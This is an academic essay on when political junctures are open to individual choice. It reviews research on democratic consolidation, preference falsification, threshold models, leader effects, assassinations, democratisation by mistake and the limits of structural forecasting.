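Suppose that 60 of 100 new democracies are consolidated, meaning that they will never fall, and that each of the other 40 has a 10 per cent chance of falling in any year. In the first year, 4 per cent of the whole group fall. After twenty years only about five of the vulnerable ones remain, so the failure rate among the surviving democracies has dropped to 0.75 per cent a year. The rate drops because most of the vulnerable democracies have fallen, which makes democracies appear to grow safer with age even though no single country has become safer.

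In a 2008 article, Svolik estimated separately how likely a democracy is to be consolidated and how soon an unconsolidated one will fall. Democracies that were poor, had presidential systems or had emerged from military rule were less likely to be consolidated. Only recessions affected when unconsolidated democracies fell. So structure seems to determine which democracies are vulnerable, while temporary shocks determine when they collapse, much as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In 2015 he distinguished military coups from takeovers by elected leaders, and found that democracies become safer from coups over time but not from takeovers. Voters facing an elected leader who gains power bit by bit have much the same problem as a dictator's allies.

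These estimates depend on whether a democracy is consolidated, which nobody can observe. A democracy with a tiny yearly risk of collapse looks the same as one with no risk until it collapses, so "consolidated" can only mean that the risk is too low for the data to detect.

Formal models of this kind also leave out some of the reasons why people act. In *Democracy as an equilibrium*, Svolik (2019) notes that in the main formal theories of democratisation, democracy arises because it helps people make believable promises, share information and avoid violence, not as an end in itself. Such a theory can't account for an officer who refuses to join a coup because he believes in elections, unless the modeller adds that belief to the officer's payoffs. Svolik regards the need to state assumptions openly as a strength, because it helps readers judge where a model stops applying.

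Even the list of players in a model can be wrong. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that in dictatorships it is often unclear which rules actually apply, or even which leaders actually hold power. A modeller listing the people who mattered in Syria in 1993 would have had no reason to include Bashar al-Asad, who was training as an eye doctor in London. His elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident the following year, and Bashar became president in 2000.

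## What makes a juncture open to choice?

A juncture might be open to choice when rules are weak, information is ambiguous, or opposing forces are closely balanced. When nobody is sure which rules apply, people have options that a settled constitution would deny them. When information is ambiguous, people can't tell what others want or will do. To be useful to a forecaster, a condition has to increase leverage and be observable before the outcome is known.

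### When rules stop binding

A rule limits people only if they expect someone to enforce it. A president whose last term is ending has no realistic option but to leave if the courts and the army would remove her for staying. If they wouldn't, she can choose to stay. When rules are weak, people who normally have no influence, such as a colonel with a few tanks, can also affect the outcome.

Researchers can look for weak rules in advance by checking how often officials get away with breaking them, or how long past constitutions lasted. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) estimates something close to this for 162 countries. It scores each country from 0 to 1 by how many supporters its leader needs to stay in power, using expert ratings of factors such as the independence of election officials and the barriers facing parties, and then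 estimates how much the score tends to move over three years. For a country with a secure leader, the typical unexplained change was about 0.1 at a score of 0.4, where institutions are neither firmly autocratic nor firmly democratic, and about 0.03 at a score of 0.8.

Rules can change a lot without anyone being able to steer them, since they may change with the price of oil. They may also change again before a choice has had much effect. Levitsky and Murillo (2013), in *Lessons from Latin America*, argue that many of the region's new democracies replace their constitutions and electoral rules radically and often, a pattern they call serial displacement. In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015), Michael Bernhard raises the same difficulty, that no choice leaves a legacy if another opening soon follows. In nineteenth-century Mexico, where presidents lasted about nine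 months on average, many successions may have been wide open without having a lasting effect.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each year there is some chance that all the rules will be replaced, after which the original choice makes no difference.

| Rules when the choice is made | Rules afterwards | Leverage at once | Yearly chance of replacement | Leverage after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
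| Strong | Strong | 0.1 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.8 | 20% | 0.001 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.8 | 1% | 0.59 |

A lasting choice is easiest to make when rules are weak now and will soon be strong. But the strength of future rules is part of what a forecaster wants to predict. Levitsky and Murillo offer a partial clue by attributing serial displacement to extreme uncertainty and to a frequent mismatch between the people who write the rules and the people who hold real power. A forecaster could therefore ask whether those who could overturn a settlement helped to make it.

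Better drafting may not be enough to make a constitution work. Most scholars would rather elites rewrite an unworkable constitution than keep it and ignore it, according to Democracy Paradox's *Institutional Weakness as a Threat to Democracy* (2021), but many countries have replaced their rules repeatedly "without ever settling into a stable equilibrium". Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo write in *The Politics of Institutional Weakness in Latin America* that struggles over enforcement have winners and losers. Some rules presumably stay weak because powerful people prefer them weak.

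### When nobody knows what the others will do

At eight in the evening on 4 August 1789, the French National Assembly met at Versailles to discuss a decree against peasant revolts. The vicomte de Noailles proposed abolishing feudal rights, one duke seconded him, and another gave up the rights over his own lands. Other nobles followed, then the clergy, then the representatives of towns and provinces. By about half past two in the morning they had ended the legal order on which their privileges rested, and the duc de Biron, laughing, asked the others what they had done.

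The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff tells this story in his Politika essay *Abdication and political collapse*, which is mostly about the German parliament's vote of 23 March 1933 to let Hitler make laws and alter the constitution by himself. Ermakoff finds the usual explanations for the Catholic Centre Party's support of the bill inadequate, whether fear, deception or sympathy with the Nazis. The Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre Party, yet all 94 of them who attended voted against the bill. Centre Party leaders were not deceived about Hitler's aims, since they had warned in speeches and internal documents that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power. They did not behave like sympathisers either. On the morning of the vote, the former chancellor Heinrich Brüning told his Centre Party colleagues that nobody had ever asked anything so monstrous of a parliament.

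The comparison with the Social Democrats shows that danger was not enough to make deputies give in, though it may have been necessary. In *The Structure of Contingency* (2015), Ermakoff argues that moments like 4 August are open because of mutual uncertainty, in which group members look to one another for a lead and nobody yet knows what the rest will do. An early speaker may then be able to move the whole group.

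The 1933 vote count illustrates why deputies would look to one another. The bill passed by 444 votes to 94. It needed two-thirds of the 538 votes cast, or 359, so defeating it would have required 86 of its supporters to vote against it. No deputy could have defeated it by changing only his own vote. He would also have had to change the votes of 85 others, and there is no way to find out now whether a speech could have done that. Before the vote, somebody could have asked each deputy privately how he meant to vote and how he expected his colleagues to vote. Widely different guesses about the same colleagues would have suggested mutual uncertainty.

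Whole populations can be just as uncertain about one another. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A hated regime can therefore look stable until shortly before it collapses. In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978, his aides were still trying to find him somewhere to live after his French visa expired in April 1979.

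In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards of siding with a popular cause against the discomfort of lying. Let x be how strongly she privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S the share of public support she expects the opposition to have. Her two options are worth

Support the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Support the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the rewards each side's supporters receive, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. If each function equals the number in its brackets, she joins the opposition when S is at least 1 − x. Someone with x = 0.9 joins once she expects a tenth of the public to do so, and someone with x = 0.6 needs to expect four-tenths. Until then, both appear loyal. If everybody's x were 0.9 and everybody expected nobody else to join, the whole country would stay outwardly loyal. It could change sides in a day if something persuaded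 people that a tenth of them were about to join the opposition.

Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, which suggests a way to measure it. Researchers could compare what people say anonymously with what they say openly, and treat a wide gap as a warning. The size of recent protests is a poor substitute for this comparison. In *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*, Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) simulated protest using results from nine experiments with 1,663 participants. When the simulated authorities kept refusing demands and protesters could not reinterpret their failures as successes, the whole population stopped protesting but became ready to use radical methods. The simulation doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that an absence of protest doesn't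 necessarily mean people are content.

### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

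If one person's threshold goes from 1 to 2, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The crowd's average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

Many of these people have great influence without being unusual. In the second crowd, either of the two people with a threshold of 2 could start the full riot by joining slightly early. In the first, anyone who refused to join would stop the riot when its size reached their threshold, so the person with a threshold of 50 could limit it to 50 people. The riot surprises observers who don't know the thresholds. An observer who knew them all could predict both outcomes exactly, but these people would have the same influence, because it comes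 from how the thresholds are spaced.

Chance can also affect who turns up. Suppose that thresholds from 0 to 99 per cent are equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 form at random. About half of these crowds will have either nobody who would start a riot, or one person who would and nobody who would join a lone rioter. Two crowds in the same city could therefore behave in opposite ways even if nothing in the city had changed.

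This may not apply much to large crowds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to each person's decision, so that someone 10 percentage points short of her threshold would still join about 12 per cent of the time. Thresholds in the population averaged 25, with a standard deviation of 12.2, which is near the value at which Granovetter had found that the number of rioters jumps from about six to nearly everyone. When people followed their thresholds strictly, nearly everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds of 100, but not in the rest. With the added randomness, practically every crowd reached full participation within 25 rounds.

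Randomness made the result more predictable because somebody nearly always acted early and bridged the gap. Crowds of 1,000 needed only ten rounds for this to happen, but groups of ten stayed hard to predict. Private errors had a similar effect in Boix and Svolik's model of a rebellion, leaving only one equilibrium. One person's hesitation is therefore more likely to matter in a cabinet than in a crowd of fifty thousand.

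Randomness doesn't always make outcomes easier to forecast, though. In populations with too few people willing to start, failure was almost certain when everyone followed their thresholds strictly, but random acts sometimes set off a riot. The simulated crowds also had plenty of time. If the police clear a real square after three rounds, a gap near the start may still decide the outcome.

### Is the leader dismantling democracy?

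An opponent's intentions can also be ambiguous. An elected president who replaces several judges may be removing corrupt ones or preparing to rule without courts. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk (2020) compared oppositions facing leaders who expanded their powers in Bolivia, Ecuador, Thailand, Turkey and Venezuela. They found that attempts to remove such a leader by irregular means contributed to democratic breakdown, while more moderate responses gained time until the next election and left democracy a chance to survive.

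Suppose, with invented numbers, that democracy's chances are as follows.

| | Opposition waits for the election | Opposition tries to oust the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader intends to end democracy | 30% | 50% |
| Leader does not | 95% | 50% |

Trying to oust the leader has a leverage of 0.2 over democracy's survival in the first row and −0.45 in the second. If the opposition thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that the leader intends to end democracy, these effects cancel out on average, and its options will seem almost equally good. Yet the choice matters a great deal whichever row is true. Better information would not change the leverage in either row, but it would let the opposition work out whether to try to oust the leader.

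In Cleary and Öztürk's cases, irregular attempts to remove a leader were especially likely after the opposition had lost elections. A leader who wins repeatedly may be better able to end democracy whatever the opposition does, so the leader's strength may explain part of the difference in outcomes. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of the leader's strength from that of the opposition's actions, although a detailed history can show whether a failed coup gave a leader powers he had not been able to get before.

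### When the sides are evenly matched

It seems natural that a small push should matter most when two sides are nearly equal. A common way to model this is the logistic curve

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where P is the probability that reformers win and x is their advantage. At balance, x is 0 and P is 0.50. A push of one unit raises P to 0.73. If the reformers are already three units ahead, the same push raises P only from 0.95 to 0.98. The leverage of the push is 0.23 at balance and 0.03 away from it.

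Much of this result comes from the choice of curve, and other assumptions give different answers. A push from 0 to 1 changes the winner only if the influences left out of x add up to between −1 and 0, while a push from 3 to 4 does so only if they add up to between −4 and −3. On the logistic curve, their sum is usually close to zero, so the first case is much more common. Acemoglu and Robinson's contest between state and society has the same property, because they too assume that small random influences are more common than large ones.

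| Other influences on the outcome | Push at balance | Push when three units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Usually small (logistic curve) | 0.50 to 0.73 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Any total from −4 to +4 equally likely | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| As in the first row, plus a foreign power that adds three units to one side or the other with equal chance | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.75 to 0.87 |

In the second row, the push has the same leverage in both positions. In the third, it has more than twice as much leverage when the reformers are ahead. When the two sides are balanced, the foreign power will probably decide the outcome. When the reformers are three units ahead, its intervention may bring the sides level, and the push can then affect the outcome. The usual claim about balance is therefore reasonable if many small influences decide the outcome, but wrong if one large outside event does.

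Leaders can also face two dangers that call for opposite responses. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect a leader who fears revolution to share power more widely, and one who fears a coup to purge disloyal supporters and rule through fewer people. They estimated the yearly risks of revolution, coup and loss of office from each leader's health and time in power, the economy and the country's institutions. They then used these estimates to predict changes in the score described earlier, across 7,269 country-years.

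A higher risk of revolution was associated with wider power-sharing, and a higher risk of coup with narrower power-sharing. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did, so near misses are worth studying. A 30-percentage-point rise in the risk of losing office roughly doubled the variance of institutional change. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that when the risks of coup and revolution are both high and about equal, the leader "must gamble" on which is greater. Institutions then become volatile, and the direction of change becomes unclear.

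They infer this last point from two opposing effects and do not test it separately in their main analysis. In their simpler estimates, a percentage point of coup risk has about 2.8 times the effect of a percentage point of revolution risk, so the two would cancel when revolution is nearly three times as likely as a coup, not when they are equally likely. An unclear direction, like the even odds of the coin and the switch, also does not show whether leaders' decisions or luck settles the outcome.

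Some balances are also very stable. In Acemoglu and Robinson's contest, a roughly level start leads to an inclusive state, and a small push at parity has no lasting effect. A small push matters most at the edges of the range of starting points that lead to that state, where one side is already well ahead and a slightly larger lead would make the other give up. A forecaster who looked only for parity would miss these cases.

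### Who decides that there is a crisis?

The political economist Mark Blyth argues in *Great Transformations* (2002), a study of the United States and Sweden in the 1930s and 1970s, that people partly construct the crises they face. In deep uncertainty, people may not know where their interests lie until somebody persuades them of what went wrong and what would fix it. Workers who blame unemployment on high wages will join a different coalition from workers who blame it on weak demand, so these explanations help shape the balance of forces.

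The burning of the German parliament building on 27 February 1933 shows how such a diagnosis can work. The Nazis used the fire in a poster calling on Germans to crush Communism and smash Social Democracy. Less than four weeks later, when parliament voted on Hitler's powers, the Communist deputies were in jail or in hiding. The fire was real, but it did not by itself require anyone to exclude a party from parliament.

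If Blyth is right, part of the x in the logistic curve results from choices, and people who supply a persuasive diagnosis can influence the outcome before any vote or battle. To test this, a researcher would need to find out which diagnoses were available, and who believed them, before one prevailed. Otherwise it is too easy to credit the outcome to whichever idea the winners held. Persuasion also has limits. A government may convince people that foreigners or greed caused a bank failure, but it will struggle to convince depositors that the bank has not failed.

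### Three conditions or one?

The three conditions often cause one another. Levitsky and Murillo attribute weak rules partly to uncertainty and to conflicts between rule-makers and power holders. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's account, leaders change the rules when they are threatened. Rules also affect information, because people can't safely say what they think without some protection for speech. When two sides are closely matched, nobody knows which will win, so more people hide their views or wait.

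A forecaster who treated the three conditions as independent could greatly underestimate how often they coincide. Suppose each is present in 10 per cent of years. If they were independent, all three would coincide in one year out of 1,000. But if the second is present in half of the years that have the first, and the third in half of the years that have both, all three coincide in 25. For the same reason, finding a second condition where the first is already present adds less evidence than it seems to.

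The conditions are also hard to identify without knowing the result. Kuran warns that a revolution exposes so many hidden conflicts that almost any writer can explain it afterwards. A historian who calls a regime's institutions weak because the regime fell has not found a cause of the fall. Even careful statistical studies can rely on some hindsight. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith count a leader as sick if he died of a chronic disease within the next five years, which a forecaster could at best have suspected. They also estimate each country's underlying risk from its whole record, including the years after the one they are predicting.

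One remedy is to list the openings first and then count how many led to change. In a US example that Capoccia describes, Curt Nichols and Adam Myers re-examined presidents who took office opposed to a weakened political order. Stephen Skowronek had argued that such presidents can remake the order, but Nichols and Myers found that some had failed to. A president's party is known on inauguration day, but later events can easily influence the judgement of whether the old order was already weak. It would be safer if the people making that judgement had read only documents from before the inauguration.

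Hidden preferences are the hardest condition to observe, but a forecaster can notice when people have reason to hide them. In September 1977, she could have seen that Iranians had no safe way to say what they thought of the shah, so their apparent loyalty was weak evidence that he was secure. She could not have concluded that he would fall, because many rulers stayed in power whose subjects also had no safe way to speak.

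## What does the evidence show about choice and predictability?

It is hard to tell whether rulers change a country's course or only preside over it, because they rarely take or lose office at random. Booms help presidents win re-election, and slumps make coups more likely. So when growth changes around the same time as the ruler, the change in growth may have led to the change of ruler. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying rulers who left office for reasons unrelated to the state of the country, such as a heart attack.

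### When a ruler dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on the leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since an assassination may be a response to the country's troubles. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident. For 57 of these, they could compare average economic growth in the five years before the death with the average in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

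Some of the contrasts are dramatic. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, in the years with data, and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who died in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 per cent. But in many of the 57 cases growth hardly changed, and the average change was almost zero. This is what we should expect if good rulers die as often as bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth moved further than usual, in either direction, when a ruler died. If successive rulers are no more alike than two picked at random, their measure is

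J = 1 + Tθ² / σ²

J is the variance of the changes in growth around a ruler's death, divided by the variance expected if rulers made no difference. T is the number of years on each side of the death, σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth, and θ is the effect of a ruler who is one standard deviation better than average. The estimated J is 1.312. With T at 5 and σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about a third richer after twenty years.

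The deaths seem to have been unrelated to the economy. Earlier growth did not predict them, and when Jones and Olken tested the data as if each death had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in growth.

Jones and Olken found a larger effect in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and could not detect one in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest for those who ruled without parties or a legislature. So structure seems to affect how much an individual ruler can do. Weak constraints may not be enough to give a ruler influence, though, because rulers of the poorest countries had no detectable effect either. Jones and Olken suggest that these countries' states may have been too weak to carry out anyone's plans.

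### When an assassin misses

These results measure growth rather than lasting institutions, so they provide little evidence about critical junctures. Assassination attempts are more relevant. People don't try to kill leaders at random, but small accidents of timing and aim often determine whether an attempt succeeds. On 8 November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded behind the place where he had been speaking.

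Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, compared successful assassination attempts on national leaders with failed ones. They found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the leader. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. The comparison would mislead if regimes that were already collapsing also guarded their rulers badly, but it is much better than comparing countries with and without assassination attempts.

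The 13 points measure the effect of the ruler's death, which is larger than the effect of deciding to attempt an assassination. An attempt's success depends partly on chance, such as whether the leader stays for another thirteen minutes. If a fifth of attempts succeed and failed ones change nothing, deciding to make an attempt raises the chance of democracy by 0.2 × 13, or 2.6 percentage points.

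Neither study tests whether a group could have coordinated. Both compare a country under one ruler with the same or a similar country under another. A ruler's death may also give other people a chance to act, for example by leaving his allies unsure whom to follow, and the estimates combine the effects of what the successor did and how everyone else responded. If democracy came because a crowd gathered on the day of the funeral, the 13 points would include the effect of the crowd's success but wouldn't explain why it succeeded.

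### Leaders or luck?

Some leaders' terms will coincide with good years even if the leaders did nothing to cause them. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test for such coincidences that doesn't rely on leaders' deaths. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome the leaders' identities appear to explain. Then they shuffle the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping each term the same length, and measure it again.

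If a country grows by 5, 5 and 1 per cent over three years, and leader A governs for the first two and leader B for the third, the leaders' identities explain all of the variation in growth. If B had governed for the first year and A for the next two, they would explain only a quarter of it. One country with two leaders proves nothing, because the real order would fit better half the time by luck. But if the real order of leaders fits better than nearly every shuffled order across more than 150 countries, luck is an unlikely explanation.

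| Leaders and outcome | Variation that the real terms appear to explain | Average after shuffling | Shuffles that fit better than the real order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Countries that changed regime | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
| Countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 51% |
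| US mayors, growth in local employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 43% |

Shuffled mayoral terms fit as well as the real ones, even though mayors look the most influential in the first column. For national leaders, the real terms fit better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. Berry and Fowler estimate that differences between leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries, and that a leader one standard deviation above the average adds about 1.5 points of growth a year. Jones and Olken found almost exactly the same, although Berry and Fowler suspected that the disruption following a sudden death might have inflated the earlier estimate. The agreement between two quite different methods is good evidence that national leaders matter, at least outside stable democracies.

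Their finding of no effect in democracies is harder to interpret because both methods detect only differences between the leaders who served. If elections reliably filtered out terrible candidates, the winners might perform about equally well, even though replacing one of them with a random citizen would be disastrous. A leader may also matter for one outcome and not another. Berry and Fowler found that differences between US governors explained about 18 per cent of the variation in property crime, but little evidence that governors affected incomes or employment.

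Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth and found that very few had a statistically significant one. Average growth during a leader's time in office was almost useless as a guide to that contribution. They also found that leaders in autocracies were no more likely than those in democracies to have a significant effect, so the difference between regimes is less settled than the other two studies suggest. Jones and Olken found that neither a ruler's age at death nor his years in power predicted whether growth would then rise or fall. When an elderly autocrat falls ill, a forecaster therefore has reason to widen the range of possible growth outcomes but little reason to shift it up or down.

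### Democracy by mistake

Rulers may change history without meaning to. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that count as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. For each, he wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, diaries and newspapers, and rated how likely it was that any of ten kinds of mistake by those in power had contributed. He defines a mistake as a choice with a lower expected payoff than another feasible choice, given the real odds rather than the odds the ruler believed. A gamble that was worth taking is therefore not a mistake, even if the ruler loses.

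Mistakes probably contributed to an average of 74 per cent of the episodes across the eight definitions (range 67 to 85 per cent). Another 23 per cent were deliberate. In the remaining 3 per cent, the ruler fell without having made a clear mistake. The most common error was alienating the army or security services. Others were using violence that provoked more protest, or calling an election and losing it. For example, General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina judged a British response "scarcely possible" when he invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina surrendered within three months, Galtieri had to resign, and his successor decided that the army had to give up power.

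These findings count against Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote. Treisman found popular unrest before 75 to 84 per cent of the episodes, as the theory predicts. But in only 4 to 6 per cent did a frightened elite extend the vote to make its promise of redistribution believable, as the theory also requires. Sometimes the crowd overthrew the elite before it had offered anything, and sometimes the protests were about a lost war or a stolen election. Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model also assumes that everyone knows the payoffs, so it can't explain a ruler who misjudges the threat of revolt, as Louis-Philippe of France did in 1848 when he refused even a small extension of the vote and lost his throne. Some elites may have acted for the theory's reasons without writing them down, so the true share could be higher than Treisman's, but it would have to be many times higher for the theory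 to describe the typical case.

The effect of the mistakes is less clear. Treisman studied only episodes that ended in democratisation, but rulers who keep power also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 autocrats face a crisis and 80 of them make a serious mistake. If 20 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20 give way to democracy, a mistake preceded 80 per cent of the democratisations. Yet the chance of democratisation was 25 per cent with or without a mistake. Treisman acknowledges this limit and makes no general causal claim.

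Hindsight is another difficulty. By Treisman's definition, a mistake must have lowered the ruler's chance of survival, so coders must judge what would have happened otherwise while knowing that the ruler fell. A research assistant independently coded 14 of the episodes and agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. This shows that Treisman's judgements weren't eccentric, but the assistant used the same sources and also knew how the episodes ended.

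Treisman combines structure and agency in a testable way. He suggests that conditions in some countries allow only dictatorship to last, in others only democracy, and in a middle group either. A ruler's mistake can change the regime only in the middle group, while elsewhere it just changes the ruler. To test this, researchers would have to collect mistakes first, including those of rulers who survived, and then check whether the consequences depended on conditions they had measured beforehand.

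### Why rich democracies last

The best evidence for structure concerns the survival of democracies. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) analysed 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. It estimated how likely an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century was to last another twenty years at different levels of income per head, excluding income from oil and similar resources.

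| Income per head | Chance of lasting twenty years | Equivalent risk of breakdown per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Just over a third | About 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Few facts about a country predict its political future as well as its income does. Earlier researchers had found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The main exception is Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismantled democracy from within even though the country was about 70 per cent richer than that.

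Brownlee and Miao also looked at backsliding, which they measured as a fall of at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. Between 2000 and 2019, democracy broke down in 8 of the 30 cases with backsliding (27 per cent) and in 20 of the roughly 95 cases without it (21 per cent). On these figures, backsliding is a much weaker warning of breakdown than low income is.

Brownlee and Miao conclude that structural conditions constrain would-be autocrats. That seems right as a forecast, but it doesn't show that choices are unimportant in rich countries. A democracy could have a 97 per cent chance of survival because its judges, officers and rival politicians can be relied on to resist, in which case their resistance would be predictable and still greatly affect the outcome. Brownlee and Miao argue that aspiring autocrats usually fail because opposition parties and disappointed former supporters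 combine against them. The paper's statistics don't show what would happen if those groups failed to act.

These results are also consistent with Treisman's, because he studied how dictatorships end, while these results concern whether democracies last. It is quite possible that democracies often begin because of blunders and then survive because of wealth.

### How well do structural forecasts hold up?

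Researchers can also partly predict upheaval from a country's structure. The best-known attempt comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of scholars. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues on the Task Force, covered civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises from 1955 to 2003. With only a few variables, its model could distinguish countries that would become unstable from those that would not, two years ahead and with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor, and partial democracies split between hostile factions were at particular risk.

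When crises are rare, a model that is 80 per cent accurate can still give mostly false alarms. Suppose a crisis begins in 2 per cent of country-years, and the model is right about 80 per cent of the countries that will have one and 80 per cent of those that won't. In 1,000 country-years, it will correctly flag 16 of the 20 crises. It will also flag 196 of the 980 quiet cases, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings will come true. Some of the false alarms may be near misses, but the model can't distinguish these from countries that were never in danger.

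The Task Force's model also became less accurate in later years. In *The Future Is a Moving Target*, published in 2020, Drew Bowlsby and colleagues retested it on different periods. It performed best in 1995 to 2004, the years the Task Force had used to check it, and relatively poorly after that. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies where the model's predicted risk was fairly low, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

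A structural model can fail because people had more room to choose, because different conditions had become important, or because its data were poor. A fall in accuracy looks the same in each case, so we can't attribute the errors to human choice on that basis alone.

### Five thousand years of noise

A newer approach tries to measure how predictable change is from different starting points. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, applied it to three sets of data, including Seshat, a database of past societies. Their Seshat sample follows 25 regions from 3800 BCE to 1800 CE, roughly one century at a time. They condensed 47 variables into two. "Scale" covers population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, and "computation" covers a society's capacity to process information and administer itself,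 through things like writing, money and government. They then fitted the equation

dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Here x is a society's position on the two measures, and F(x) is how fast and in what direction societies at that position tend to move. D(x) is how widely actual changes scatter around that tendency, and dW is a random shock. Societies generally moved towards greater scale and computation. The scatter was larger among small societies than among large, highly organised ones, so a chiefdom's next century was harder to predict than an empire's.

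Bae and colleagues call a change atypical if it is improbable under their fitted equation. They score each change as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability of a change at least that far from the expected one. If a society ends up three standard deviations from its expected position along one of the two measures, p is about 0.011 and the score is about 2. In Latium, the region around Rome, scores rose above 2 around 100 BCE, when scale increased unusually fast, and again around 1 CE, when computation increased unusually fast. Both were periods of upheaval as the Republic gave way to the Empire.

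They also use a crude test for a legacy, checking whether an atypical change left the society in an unexpected position at the next observation. Another atypical change, in Latium around 600 CE, had faded by the next observation. Because the observations are a century apart, the test can't identify a decade in which somebody might have chosen differently, and it covers only one century after the change.

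"Irreversible" also has a special meaning here. Bae and colleagues compare the probability of a sequence of changes with that of the same sequence in reverse, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. A step that is three times as likely as its reverse scores about 1.1, and one less likely than its reverse has a negative score. A high score doesn't mean that nobody could undo the change. Latium's average over more than two millennia was close to zero, because its ordinary changes followed the general tendency and its atypical ones went against it almost as strongly. An empire that rises and then falls can therefore have a low score, even if the fall leaves permanent marks that the two measures don't capture.

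Bae and colleagues' results for 148 modern countries between 1992 and 2022 are more useful for finding windows for collective action. Rich countries between autocracy and democracy had a weak overall tendency but a large scatter, so a wide range of changes was plausible, as we would expect in an open period. But D(x), the measure of scatter, includes everything that the variables leave out, whether that is a president's decision, a pandemic or an error in the data. It measures how uncertain the forecast should be, and it can't distinguish chance from choice. Bae and colleagues also say that a high score does not identify a critical juncture.

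### When did it become inevitable?

No dataset records what would have happened otherwise, so calling a period open is partly a judgement. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, examines how experts make such judgements. In one experiment, they asked experts how likely a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had been at successive points in the crisis, and how likely a more violent end had been. At any given moment, the two probabilities should add up to 1.

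The wording of the task affected how likely experts thought it had been that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in violence. Some experts considered violent endings as a single possibility. Others first worked through specific kinds, such as fighting that stayed local or spread, and fighting with or without nuclear weapons. The second group thought violence had been more likely overall, although they had learned no new facts about the crisis.

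In an invented example, an expert gives the Cuban missile crisis a 0.7 probability of ending in peace and a 0.3 probability of ending in violence. Asked separately about four violent endings, she might give 0.15 to an air strike on Cuba, 0.15 to a clash at sea, 0.1 to a battle over Berlin and 0.1 to a nuclear exchange, which add up to 0.5. If she still gives peace 0.7, her total is 1.2. Dividing each probability by 1.2 makes them add up to 1, but violence is then 0.42 instead of 0.3, and a longer list would probably raise it further.

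Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with different thinking styles made different errors. Those who liked simple, complete explanations tended to reject the idea that events they had already explained could easily have gone otherwise. More open-minded experts readily accepted such ideas, but were more likely to assign too much probability to too many scenarios. So a scholar's belief that an outcome was inevitable, or that it nearly didn't happen, may partly reflect how that scholar thinks.

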